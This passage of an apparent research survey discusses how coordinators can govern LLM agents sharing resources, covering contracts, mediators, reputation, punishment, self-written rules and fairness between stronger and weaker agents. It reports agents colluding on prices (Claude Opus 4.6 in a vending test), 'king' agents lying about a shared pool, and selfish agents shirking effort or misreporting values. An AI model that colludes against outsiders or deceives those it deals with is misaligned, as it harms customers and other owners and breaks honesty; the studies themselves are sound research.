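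These percentages are no guide to real tax policy. The measure divides each worker's benefit by their income, so it heavily favors low earners, and Congress didn't set the federal rates to maximize it. The more useful finding for a coordinator is that welfare was higher when the planner changed the rates less often. When it changed them every 8 steps, welfare reached only 62% of the best level, because the workers had no time to adjust and the planner was judging each tax by a temporary response. Welfare reached 85% with 64 steps between changes and 90% with 128, but waiting longer than that didn't help.

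### Adjusting a rule while it is in force

A coordinator may have to set a rule before it knows much about the agents. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, using agents that label images for pay. The coordinator usually can't check the labels, so it pays each agent based on whether its label matches another agent's.

Suppose there are two possible labels, each agent is right 90% of the time, and examining an image costs it 0.1. Two honest agents then agree on 82% of images. If the coordinator pays 5/32 for agreement and charges 5/32 for disagreement, an honest agent earns (0.82 − 0.18) × 5/32 = 0.1, exactly its cost. This is the smallest payment that works, but it fails if the agents are any less accurate. At 80% accuracy, they agree on 68% of images and earn only 0.056, so they have no reason to take part. Payments of plus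 and minus 1 cost far more but keep agents honest at any accuracy down to 66%.

The adaptive method starts with generous payments and reduces them as the coordinator learns:

1. For an initial period, the coordinator buys correct answers from an expert and rewards agents that match them.
2. It uses the reports to estimate how often agents agree, and sets a payment with a safety margin large enough to cover the likely error in that estimate.
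3. It keeps the payment fixed for a period, re-estimates from all the reports so far, and reduces the margin. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so the changes become rarer.

The total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and no method that keeps agents honest can do much better in the worst case. In 1,000 simulated runs of a million rounds each, honesty was always the most profitable choice. Han and colleagues programmed the agents to be honest and calculated what lying would have earned them, so the simulations test the payments, not how agents would choose to behave.

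A coordinator could use the same kind of margin on the lake. If early observations show only that the two insistent agents take between 12 and 18 tons each, it can plan for 18 and set the quota for the other three at 4.7 tons each. As the estimate narrows to 15, it can raise the quota to 6.7. However, Han and colleagues assume that agents care only about the current round and their accuracy doesn't change. An agent that looks further ahead has a reason to distort what the coordinator learns, as the poacher did.

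### When agents adapt to the rule

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns observed under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. Karten and colleagues make this point about the standard formula for tax rates, which requires an estimate of how strongly people respond to taxes. That response changes when the rates do.

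On the lake, a change in just one agent can exhaust the fish. Suppose the coordinator has set the quota at 6.7 tons for three obedient agents, and one of their owners switches to an insistent agent that takes 15. The catch rises to 58.3 tons, and the next month begins with 83.3 tons in the lake instead of 100. Even if the coordinator notices at once and bans the two remaining obedient agents from fishing, the three insistent agents take 45 tons a month, more than a lake of that size can replace. The fish run out in the fifth month. The coordinator could have prevented this by planning for three insistent agents from the beginning, with a quota of 2.5 tons, but while only two agents insist, that quota leaves 12.5 tons of the safe catch unused every month.

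A coordinator can also develop the rule in a simulation where the agents keep adapting. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) does this with a tax planner and four agents that gather materials, build houses and keep learning. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), a planner divides the output of each of many overlapping local pools among participants whose strategies evolve. A rule developed this way has at least been tried on agents that change, but real owners may change their agents in ways the simulation doesn't include.

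A rule can also work better as players adapt to it. Koster and colleagues had 80 groups play three games in a row, some under the retrained allocator and others under the proportional rule. The total that players kept rose from the first game to the third under the allocator and fell under the proportional rule. An AI agent could play thousands of games in a simulation before its owner deploys it, so three games are only weak evidence that the allocator would keep working against such agents.

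The tax experiment shows that judging a rule before agents have adjusted to it gives poor results, but the lake can collapse while the coordinator waits. An online service recovers quickly from overload, so its coordinator can try a new limit on a small part of the traffic and wait for agents to adjust. Where recovery is slow or impossible, the coordinator has to watch agents adjust in simulation instead, and the first real version of the rule needs a wide safety margin.

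## Contracts, mediators, reputation and punishment

Agents can also restrain one another, which matters most where no coordinator can impose a limit or a charge. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, an agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does.

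### Retaliation and reputation

If the same two agents keep meeting, each can punish the other later. Suppose both play grim trigger and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. If they cooperate throughout, each expects 5 × 2 = 10. An agent that defects at the start gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the four later rounds it expects, or 7 in total. With these payoffs, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If the agents know which round is the last, cooperation can break down in that round and then in each earlier one, as happened with the matchers on the shared connection.

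Repeated interaction deters cheating only if each agent can recognize its partner and remember what that partner did. An agent that meets a new partner every time can't retaliate against the one that cheated it. Reputation systems address this by showing each agent's record to its new partners.

A list of past defections isn't enough to judge an agent by. Suppose A cheats B, and C later defects against A as punishment. When D meets C, the record shows that C defected. If D punishes C for it, agents have less reason to punish cheats. Under a rule called standing, an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. To apply this rule, D needs A's record as well as C's.

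Reputation also fails if agents can easily change their names. If partners trust newcomers, an agent that defects under a new name every round gets 3 each time instead of 2, so deterring it requires each name change to reduce its payoff by more than 1. Distrusting newcomers harms the honest ones too.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision, following a plan the mediator announces in advance. In this example, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table gives one agent's payoff.

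| The agent's choice | Other agent delegates | Other agent defects | Other agent cooperates on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate on its own | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent delegates too. The mediator must threaten to defect for a lone delegator, because if it cooperated, the other agent could stay out, defect and get 3.

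Requiring everyone to delegate is risky in a large group. If each of 64 agents has a 99% chance of delegating, all 64 do so only 53% of the time. In the public goods game with a growth factor of 2, the mediator could instead contribute for its delegators whenever at least 60 agents delegate. If exactly 60 delegate, they get about 1.9 each and the four outsiders get about 2.9 each. No delegator gains by leaving, because the mediator would then stop contributing and everyone would get 1. But every agent would rather be one of the four outsiders, and the plan doesn't determine which four they are.

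A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. A lone defector now gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. The cooperating agent also gets 1.5, more than the 1 it would get by defecting too, since the two payments would then cancel out. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whatever the other agent does, and the same holds for any payment above 1. The payment works like a coordinator's charge on free-riding, except that the agents agree to it and keep the money among themselves.

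Contracts can also help when only one side benefits from restraint. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, one agent can give up 1 unit to give the other 10. The second agent has no action that could reward or punish the first, but a contract lets it pay 5 for the favor, and both finish with 5.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each support mutual cooperation among self-interested agents. For repetition and reputation, the result requires further rounds to be likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four. Agents can refuse to delegate to a mediator, reject the contract or never begin to cooperate, so the theory doesn't show which outcome to expect from real agents.

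### What LLM agents did with each arrangement

CoopEval, the benchmark Tewolde and colleagues built, compares the four arrangements using the same agents. These ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played in every combination. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, there were three games:

- The public goods game has three agents and a growth factor of 1.5.
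- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that amount. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number gets it plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each agent therefore wants to name one less than its partner, down to 2.
- In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more with another, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

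In the repeated games, agents saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. One version of reputation showed agents their partner's record, and the other also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a plan, and the agents voted on which to use. They then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.

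The table gives average payoffs. The overall score averages the four games on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Overall score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Everyone defects / cooperates* | *1 / 2* | *1 / 1.5* | *2 / 5* | *4 / 10* | *0 / 1* | |
| None | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
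| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, wider record | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement, the newer models almost always defected, usually in 100% of cases. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time except in the public goods game, where it defected in about 80% of cases. It scored lower as a result, averaging 0.72 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the other models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28.

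Contracts had the best overall score, but their lead over mediation came almost entirely from the public goods game. Repetition did better than either in the trust game. A coordinator should look for the game closest to its own problem before relying on the overall ranking.

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round. The wider record, which the standing rule needs, reduced it further. That record may have held more than the models could use, since shortening it from three rounds to two raised the average in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 1.36 to 1.54. When agents saw only their partner's record, lowering the chance of another round from 90% to 70% raised the average from 1.32 to 1.54. This is harder to explain, because agents should care less about their reputation when they are less likely to need it.

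Under the reputation mechanism, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just defected.

In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts the agents proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, compared with 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o and Qwen did worse with mediators because they often failed to delegate to a good one. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was best but still randomized its choice to "stay unpredictable".

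The last column of the table gives the scores after the replicator dynamics described earlier. With mediation or contracts, selection mostly removes unreliable agents instead of cooperative ones. Under mediation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, GPT-4o earned 1.31 while the other models earned between 1.75 and 2.08. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this calculation for reputation, because a model's payoff there depends on a series of partners.

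A contract can raise the group's total payoff and still leave a signer worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than it would have received under full cooperation. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

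Each combination of models, game and arrangement was run only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing. The conditions were also favorable, since groups had two or three members, records were accurate, and software carried out every plan and payment exactly as written. A real service would have to settle disputes about what an agent did before collecting a payment.

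### What a contract leaves out

A contract can only cover actions that somebody can check. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents also chose how much effort to put in. Contracts could cover cooperation but not effort. The table shows how often agents reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, averaged over five models.

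| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| No added instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximize the group's total | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

Agents instructed to put themselves first cooperated 82% of the time under enforced contracts, but they often kept to the terms while cutting their effort. Enforcement mattered for these agents, while a promise worked as well as an enforced contract for agents without that instruction. A coordinator has to expect some owners to tell their agents to be selfish.

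Huang and colleagues also prove that a contract can't achieve the best total if it can't distinguish between situations that call for different actions and, in some of those situations, fails to make the best outcome an equilibrium. The second condition makes the theorem narrower than the paper's title suggests, and the loss follows almost directly from it.

In a version of the fishing game, agents could have written a contract that achieved the best catch, but usually didn't. They set limits well below what the lake could sustain and seldom raised them. When an active contract was clearly wasteful, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. Enforced contracts kept groups of selfish agents fishing for longer but did not increase the total catch. Selfish agents still tried to exceed their limit in 28% of rounds, even though the software capped every catch at that limit.

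Agents instructed to maximize the group's total also did much better in the fishing game, as expected, because the instruction removes the conflict that the contract was meant to manage. But the instruction doesn't protect against other owners' agents, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse.

### Agents that pay to punish

A contract sets the penalty before anyone acts. Agents can also wait and decide afterward whether to punish, but then somebody has to bear the cost. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether LLM agents would do this. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent went through three steps:

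1. It joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't.
2. It decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions grew by 60%, and the members of its group shared them equally.
3. If its group allowed sanctions, it could spend up to 20 further tokens on them. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

The agents couldn't communicate, and their labels changed every round, so none of them could build a reputation. The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

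If all seven agents join the same group and six contribute everything, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. The other six could deter this by spending one punishment token each, which would take 18 tokens from the free-rider. If the free-rider then began to contribute, each of the six would gain about 4.6 tokens a round. But each would get that benefit even if it left the punishing to the others, so members also have an incentive to free-ride on enforcement.

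In the next table, a free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Joined the group with sanctions | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
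| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

Only reasoning models free-rode, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. However, the results for o3-mini's three settings don't show a steady trend, and all these models are now old. In CoopEval, newer models defected in one-round games with or without reasoning. The CoopEval agents had instructions to maximize their own points, which may explain why the models without reasoning defected there but cooperated in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study.

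The experiment also doesn't show that punishment caused the cooperation. GPT-4o agents never punished anyone, yet none of them free-rode. Agents that were already willing to contribute may have preferred the group with sanctions. All the models rewarded more than they punished, while people in an earlier version of the experiment punished more than they rewarded.

Punishment can also destroy much of what cooperation produces. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment removes a total of 4 tokens from the two agents. At its high setting, o3-mini contributed enough that it would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without punishment, but it earned 37. That is less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

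### Agents that write their own rules

Agents can also make rules for the whole group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents govern a shared fishing lake. Each month, agents could propose laws as short Python programs. Software tested every proposal and previewed its effects for the voters. A law that won a majority then ran automatically every month. It could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove a member.

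Each agent needed 7 units of fish a month, or 35 for the group. An agent that couldn't meet its need from its catch or savings left the game permanently. A run counted as a success if the group reached month 12 without anyone leaving this way, even if a law had removed a member. Rehm ran each of eight models five times per condition, making 40 runs per condition.

| Setting | Catch the lake can finally sustain | Success without laws | Success with laws |
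|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight supply | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain of 22.5 percentage points under abundance comes from nine more successful runs out of 40. It is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.035), but not after correction for the six comparisons (*p* = 0.21). Under fatal scarcity, the ability to make laws added only one successful run.

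The agents often proposed a workable response to scarcity, which was to pass laws removing members. A sustainable catch of 28 is exactly enough for four agents. Across all three settings, laws whose preview named the member to be removed made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these laws passed. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of 118 such proposals would have removed two or more agents at once, which was more than necessary.

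Votes depended heavily on how the preview presented a removal. Rehm tested two versions of one law, in which the removal happened either immediately or in a later crisis. When the preview named the agent to be removed, 8% of votes were in favor. When the removal was deferred and the preview showed no effect, 55% were. Most voters who approved the deferred version had noticed the removal, since two thirds of voters mentioned it in their explanations. Instructions had an even larger effect. Under fatal scarcity, a sentence about duty to the community led agents to accept their own removal in 91% of votes, while a sentence about self-interest reduced this to 2.5%.

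A coordinator that lets agents vote on rules should test each proposed rule under a shortage as well as under normal conditions, and show the voters which agents would lose access. The agents would then be better informed when they consent to a rule, but they would probably also reject some rules that the group needs.

Starting with a shared reserve of 100 units raised the success rate under fatal scarcity to 27.5%, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the reserve. Extended reasoning also raised the success rate to 27.5%, but every successful group removed a member. When one agent could make laws without a vote, the success rate was 15%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement.

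### Cooperation against outsiders

The arrangements that help agents share a resource can also help them exploit people outside the agreement. For example, CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma can represent two sellers setting prices, where a higher number is a higher price. Contracts raised the agents' average payoff in that game from 2.19 to 4.13. This counts as cooperation in the benchmark, but between sellers it would be collusion to charge customers more.

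Contracts also make some forms of cheating safer for the cheater. In the VCG auction described earlier, A could pay C to report a value of zero. Without a contract, C might take the money and bid anyway, but an enforceable contract removes that risk.

Agents may collude without being told to. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. In a test where agents ran vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

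Such agreements are fragile in some markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion took longer to begin and was less robust as the number of LLM sellers grew from two to five. Collusion also broke down when LLM agents faced simpler pricing programs that learn by trial and error, because those programs couldn't interpret the LLM agents' attempts to coordinate. But a coordinator can't safely rely on large, mixed groups to prevent collusion, because useful restraint is also harder to sustain in large groups.

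Cooperation and collusion differ in their effect on outsiders. If agents agree to send fewer requests to an overloaded service, other users get faster answers. But if agents that resell appointment slots agree to release fewer of them, everyone else pays more. A coordinator that enforces contracts can require agents to register them and refuse any that would harm outsiders. Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment on simulated markets in which a prohibition in the prompt was unreliable, but an enforced rule worked.

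### Choosing an arrangement

Contracts are a good starting point if somebody can verify the important actions and collect payments. Mediation is better if payments are impractical but agents can let a third party act for them. None of these arrangements will work well on a service with thousands of anonymous users until those users have lasting identities, so the coordinator may have to impose its own limits first.

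| Arrangement | Where it fits | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same few agents meet often | Recognizable partners, memory and no known last round | In larger groups, retaliation also hurts agents that cooperated |
| Reputation | Partners change but identities last | Accurate shared records and names that are costly to replace | Agents distrust good records, or cheats return under new names |
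| Mediation | Agents can hand over control of their actions | A trusted third party that follows a published plan | Agents don't delegate, or each waits for others to do so |
| Contract | Others can verify the actions that matter | Consent from every party, transferable payments and enforcement | Agents cut back on whatever the contract omits, or sign bad terms |
| Punishment by members | Misuse becomes clear only afterward | Members who can identify the offender and will pay to punish it | Members leave the cost to others, or punish so much that everyone loses |
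| Rules agents write themselves | Conditions change and members can judge proposals | Testing, voting, automatic enforcement and preferably a reserve | Members reject necessary rules when somebody must lose access |

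## Fairness between owners with stronger and weaker agents

A shared resource can survive and produce a high total benefit while some owners get almost nothing from it. There are several common tests of fairness, and they often give conflicting results.

Suppose owners A, B and C share a machine for 12 hours, six by day and six at night. A day hour is worth 6 to A, 3 to B and 1 to C. A night hour is worth nothing to A, 3 to B and 2 to C.

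- Equal shares: every owner gets the same amount of everything, here two day hours and two night hours.
- Proportionality: each of *n* owners gets at least 1/*n* of what the whole resource would be worth to it. All 12 hours would be worth 36 to A, 36 to B and 18 to C, so they need at least 12, 12 and 6.
- Envy-freeness: no owner would rather have another owner's share.
- Greatest benefit to the worst-off: no other division would give more to whoever gets least.
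- The Gini coefficient: this measure of inequality, used earlier to compare allocation rules, has no pass mark. To calculate it, add up the differences in benefit between every pair of owners, then divide by the number of owners times the total benefit. With three owners it can be at most 0.67, when one of them gets everything.

| Division | A gets | B gets | C gets | Benefits (A, B, C) | Total | Gini | Tests passed |
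|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 6 day | 6 night | nothing | 36, 18, 0 | 54 | 0.44 | none |
| Bare proportionality | 5 day | 1 day, 3 night | 3 night | 30, 12, 6 | 48 | 0.33 | proportionality |
| Equal shares, then a swap | 4 day | 2 day, 2 night | 4 night | 24, 12, 8 | 44 | 0.24 | proportionality, envy-freeness |
| Equal benefits | 2 day | 4 day | 6 night | 12, 12, 12 | 36 | 0 | proportionality, worst-off |
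| Equal shares | 2 day, 2 night | 2 day, 2 night | 2 day, 2 night | 12, 12, 6 | 30 | 0.13 | equal shares, proportionality, envy-freeness |

No division passes every test. Equal benefits give the worst-off owner the best possible result, but the total is a third below its maximum, and A would rather have B's four day hours than its own two. The Gini coefficient can also be misleading. If A and C start from equal shares and swap A's night hours for C's day hours, both gain and B loses nothing, yet the coefficient rises from 0.13 to 0.24.

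Proportionality and envy-freeness depend only on how each owner values the shares. The other measures of benefit compare one owner's benefit with another's, so the coordinator must rely on the agents' reports. If A's agent claims that a day hour is worth only 3, a coordinator that equalizes benefits will give A about 3.4 day hours instead of 2, and A's true benefit will rise from 12 to about 20.6. A division that looks equal can therefore reward the agent that is better at deceiving the coordinator.

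The tests also don't account for why an hour is worth less to C. C's work may matter less, or C's agent may need three hours for a job that B's agent finishes in two. In the second case, a coordinator that maximizes total value gives C nothing because C's agent is slow.

### A market run by stronger and weaker agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which owners can be unequal: whether they can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. The best-known test of differences in agent quality with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received $100 to spend in a week-long market. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. The agents then traded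 on the company's messaging platform without consulting their owners.

Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the Opus-only markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

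| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal (1–7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly 12–13% of the price, whether buying or selling. In one case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller.

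People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, employees rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. This split could easily be chance, but a real preference could also go undetected in such a small group, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to agree for the result to be statistically significant. The experiment shows that owners can easily miss a loss of this size, but it doesn't show that they are unable to detect one.

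The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and they traded with colleagues for small sums. Anthropic also notes that the price estimates could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. A larger limitation for shared resources is that the agents bargained over separate items, so a weak agent's loss was mostly another owner's gain. In a common pool, a stronger agent might take more at the others' expense, or it might account for regrowth well enough to preserve the pool for everyone.

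### Better models don't always get more

Independent studies also find gaps, though not always in favor of the stronger model. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested agents bargaining over real products, including cars and houses. The baseline was the price reached when both agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested. Replacing the seller's agent with one of three weaker models lowered the price by 7–14%, while replacing the buyer's agent raised it by only 1–2%.

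Zhu and colleagues describe the 14% as lost earnings, but it is a fall in the sale price. The seller's costs didn't change, so profit must have fallen by a larger percentage. The figures come from 39 products that every pair of agents managed to trade, and houses affect them far more than phones do. The models are also old, and the weakest is GPT-3.5. A larger budget didn't always help the buyer. Agents with large budgets tended to settle early, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

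In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the level of demand bargained over a supply contract with a seller who didn't. Within one family of models, the stronger agent did better. For example, against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the joint gain and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%.

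That advantage didn't hold reliably across companies. When the companies' leading models bargained with one another, Google's Gemini kept 48% of the gain as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27%, although Liang and Xu rate Qwen as highly capable too. An owner therefore can't assume that the most capable model on a general ranking will bargain best. The least capable group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for the other groups.

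### Whether agents only replace human skill

People have always bargained with unequal skill, so unequal agents might just replace one inequality with another. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing kinds, and adds that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users. Owners who are bad at haggling or filling in forms have the most to gain from a competent agent.

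Sharp and colleagues give two reasons to expect something new. An owner can run many agents at once, which is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool, and the agents compete directly with one another at machine speed. Because a skilled agent can attend thousands of meetings at once, its owner's advantage is no longer limited by the time one human negotiator has.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so everyone's goal was to capture as much of the $4,000 difference as possible. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them. In other negotiations, people bargained directly with each other.

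Results were at least as spread out when agents bargained as when people did, so the agents did not even out differences in human skill. Owners' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in the agents' results, and the wording of the instructions explained 63%. The effects of gender and personality were sometimes the reverse of those in bargaining between people, so delegation can change who does better. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency".

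Using a better model made little difference in the car negotiation experiment. In Project Deal it did matter, and aggressive instructions had no detectable effect. One likely reason is that the car negotiators wrote and tested a full plan, while the Project Deal employees gave a short interview that Anthropic turned into instructions. More detailed instructions from the owner leave fewer decisions to the model.

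Neither experiment settles the question, because neither compares the same people's results in person, with a standard agent, and with an agent they pay for. Suppose the best quarter of negotiators beat the worst quarter by $800 in person, by $300 when everyone has the same agent, and by $1,000 when they buy their own. Giving everyone the same agent would then narrow the gap, while having people buy their own would widen it. If the gap with purchased agents were instead about $800, the replacement view would look right about the gap's size, but a coordinator would still want to know whether the same people lose. This matters because an advantage based on income is harder to defend than one based on talent, since people with higher incomes can already buy so much else.

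### One agent that can take the rest

An owner can also lose out because another agent has more power, however capable the agents are. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested this with groups of four agents that all ran on the same model. They shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. The pool regrew like the fishing lake, doubling after each round up to $120, but the game ended if less than $12 was left. In each round, an agent earned

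(amount it took) / 3 + (amount left in the pool) / 4.

In the equal version, all four chose at the same time and could take up to $30 each. A "boss" had the same limit but chose last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chose last and could take everything left. In the harshest version, the king first announced the size of the pool to the others and could lie about it. The table gives the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds for six of the eleven models, with five runs per cell.

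| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King that can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king that could lie. The kings of these six models misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to be the cause, since replacing them with neutral labels made almost no difference in the two models Borah checked.

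Most of these kings used their power badly even from a selfish point of view. If the king and the other three players take $15 each, the remaining $60 doubles to $120 and everyone earns 20 per round, or 240 in all. A king that instead seizes the $75 left by the others in the first round earns 25 and ends the game. As on the lake, the king does best by holding back until the last round and then seizing the rest, which earns 245 in total. When Borah asked the models separately whether grabbing or restraint would pay more over several rounds, they answered correctly 92–96% of the time, so many of them apparently knew that restraint would pay more but grabbed anyway.

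The harm was therefore mostly to the group's combined earnings. With GPT-4o mini, adding a king cut them from about 1,032 to 42 and raised the Gini coefficient from almost 0 to 0.35.

The design is based on a 2011 experiment with people, in which 19 kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o took $17.40 in its first round and GPT-4o mini took $72.60. The comparison favors the models, because the people played only one round and had no future supply to protect.

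Every agent in a run used the same model, so these results don't show what happens when a strong agent meets weak ones. But a better agent could give its owner more power. On a service that fills requests as they arrive, an owner with a faster agent might see the others' use and respond before they can, which is roughly the boss's position.

### Remedies and their costs

A coordinator could provide one common agent for everyone. This removes differences in quality that come from some owners paying for better agents, but the car experiment suggests that differences in instructions would remain. A common agent also may not be neutral. When Liang and Xu had copies of the same model bargain with each other, buyers got 40% of the gain on average with OpenAI's models and 70% with Qwen, so the choice of model would favor one side of the market. Copies also tend to make similar choices, as the agents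 that crowded onto one server did. Unless the coordinator bans private agents, richer owners can still bring better ones.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions another proposal, which is to certify agents and let them deal only with others of similar ability. This could work for bargaining if there were a reliable measure of ability. It doesn't suit a common pool, because all the agents draw on the same stock even if they never deal with one another.

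Simple rules can make an agent's skill matter little. In the VCG auctions described earlier, for example, even the small Llama model lost nothing by often misreporting its value. Simplifying the conversation is not enough, since the differences between companies' models persisted when Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers.

A simple rule gives up some of the possible benefit. In the machine example, equal shares produce a total of 30, and one swap raises it to 44. The coordinator could start from equal shares and allow voluntary swaps, but weak agents may agree to bad ones. A program could prevent losses by blocking any swap that leaves an owner below the value of its equal share, provided the owner has stated its values correctly. Strong agents could still keep most of the gain from each swap.

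Disclosure would at least tell owners how their agents compare with others. In *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, suggests that firms should be more open about their use of AI. But the other side can also see a public label. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players presented as AI earned about 18% less than players presented as human, even when the label said they were acting for a person. Publicly labeling an agent as weak could attract agents looking for someone to exploit.

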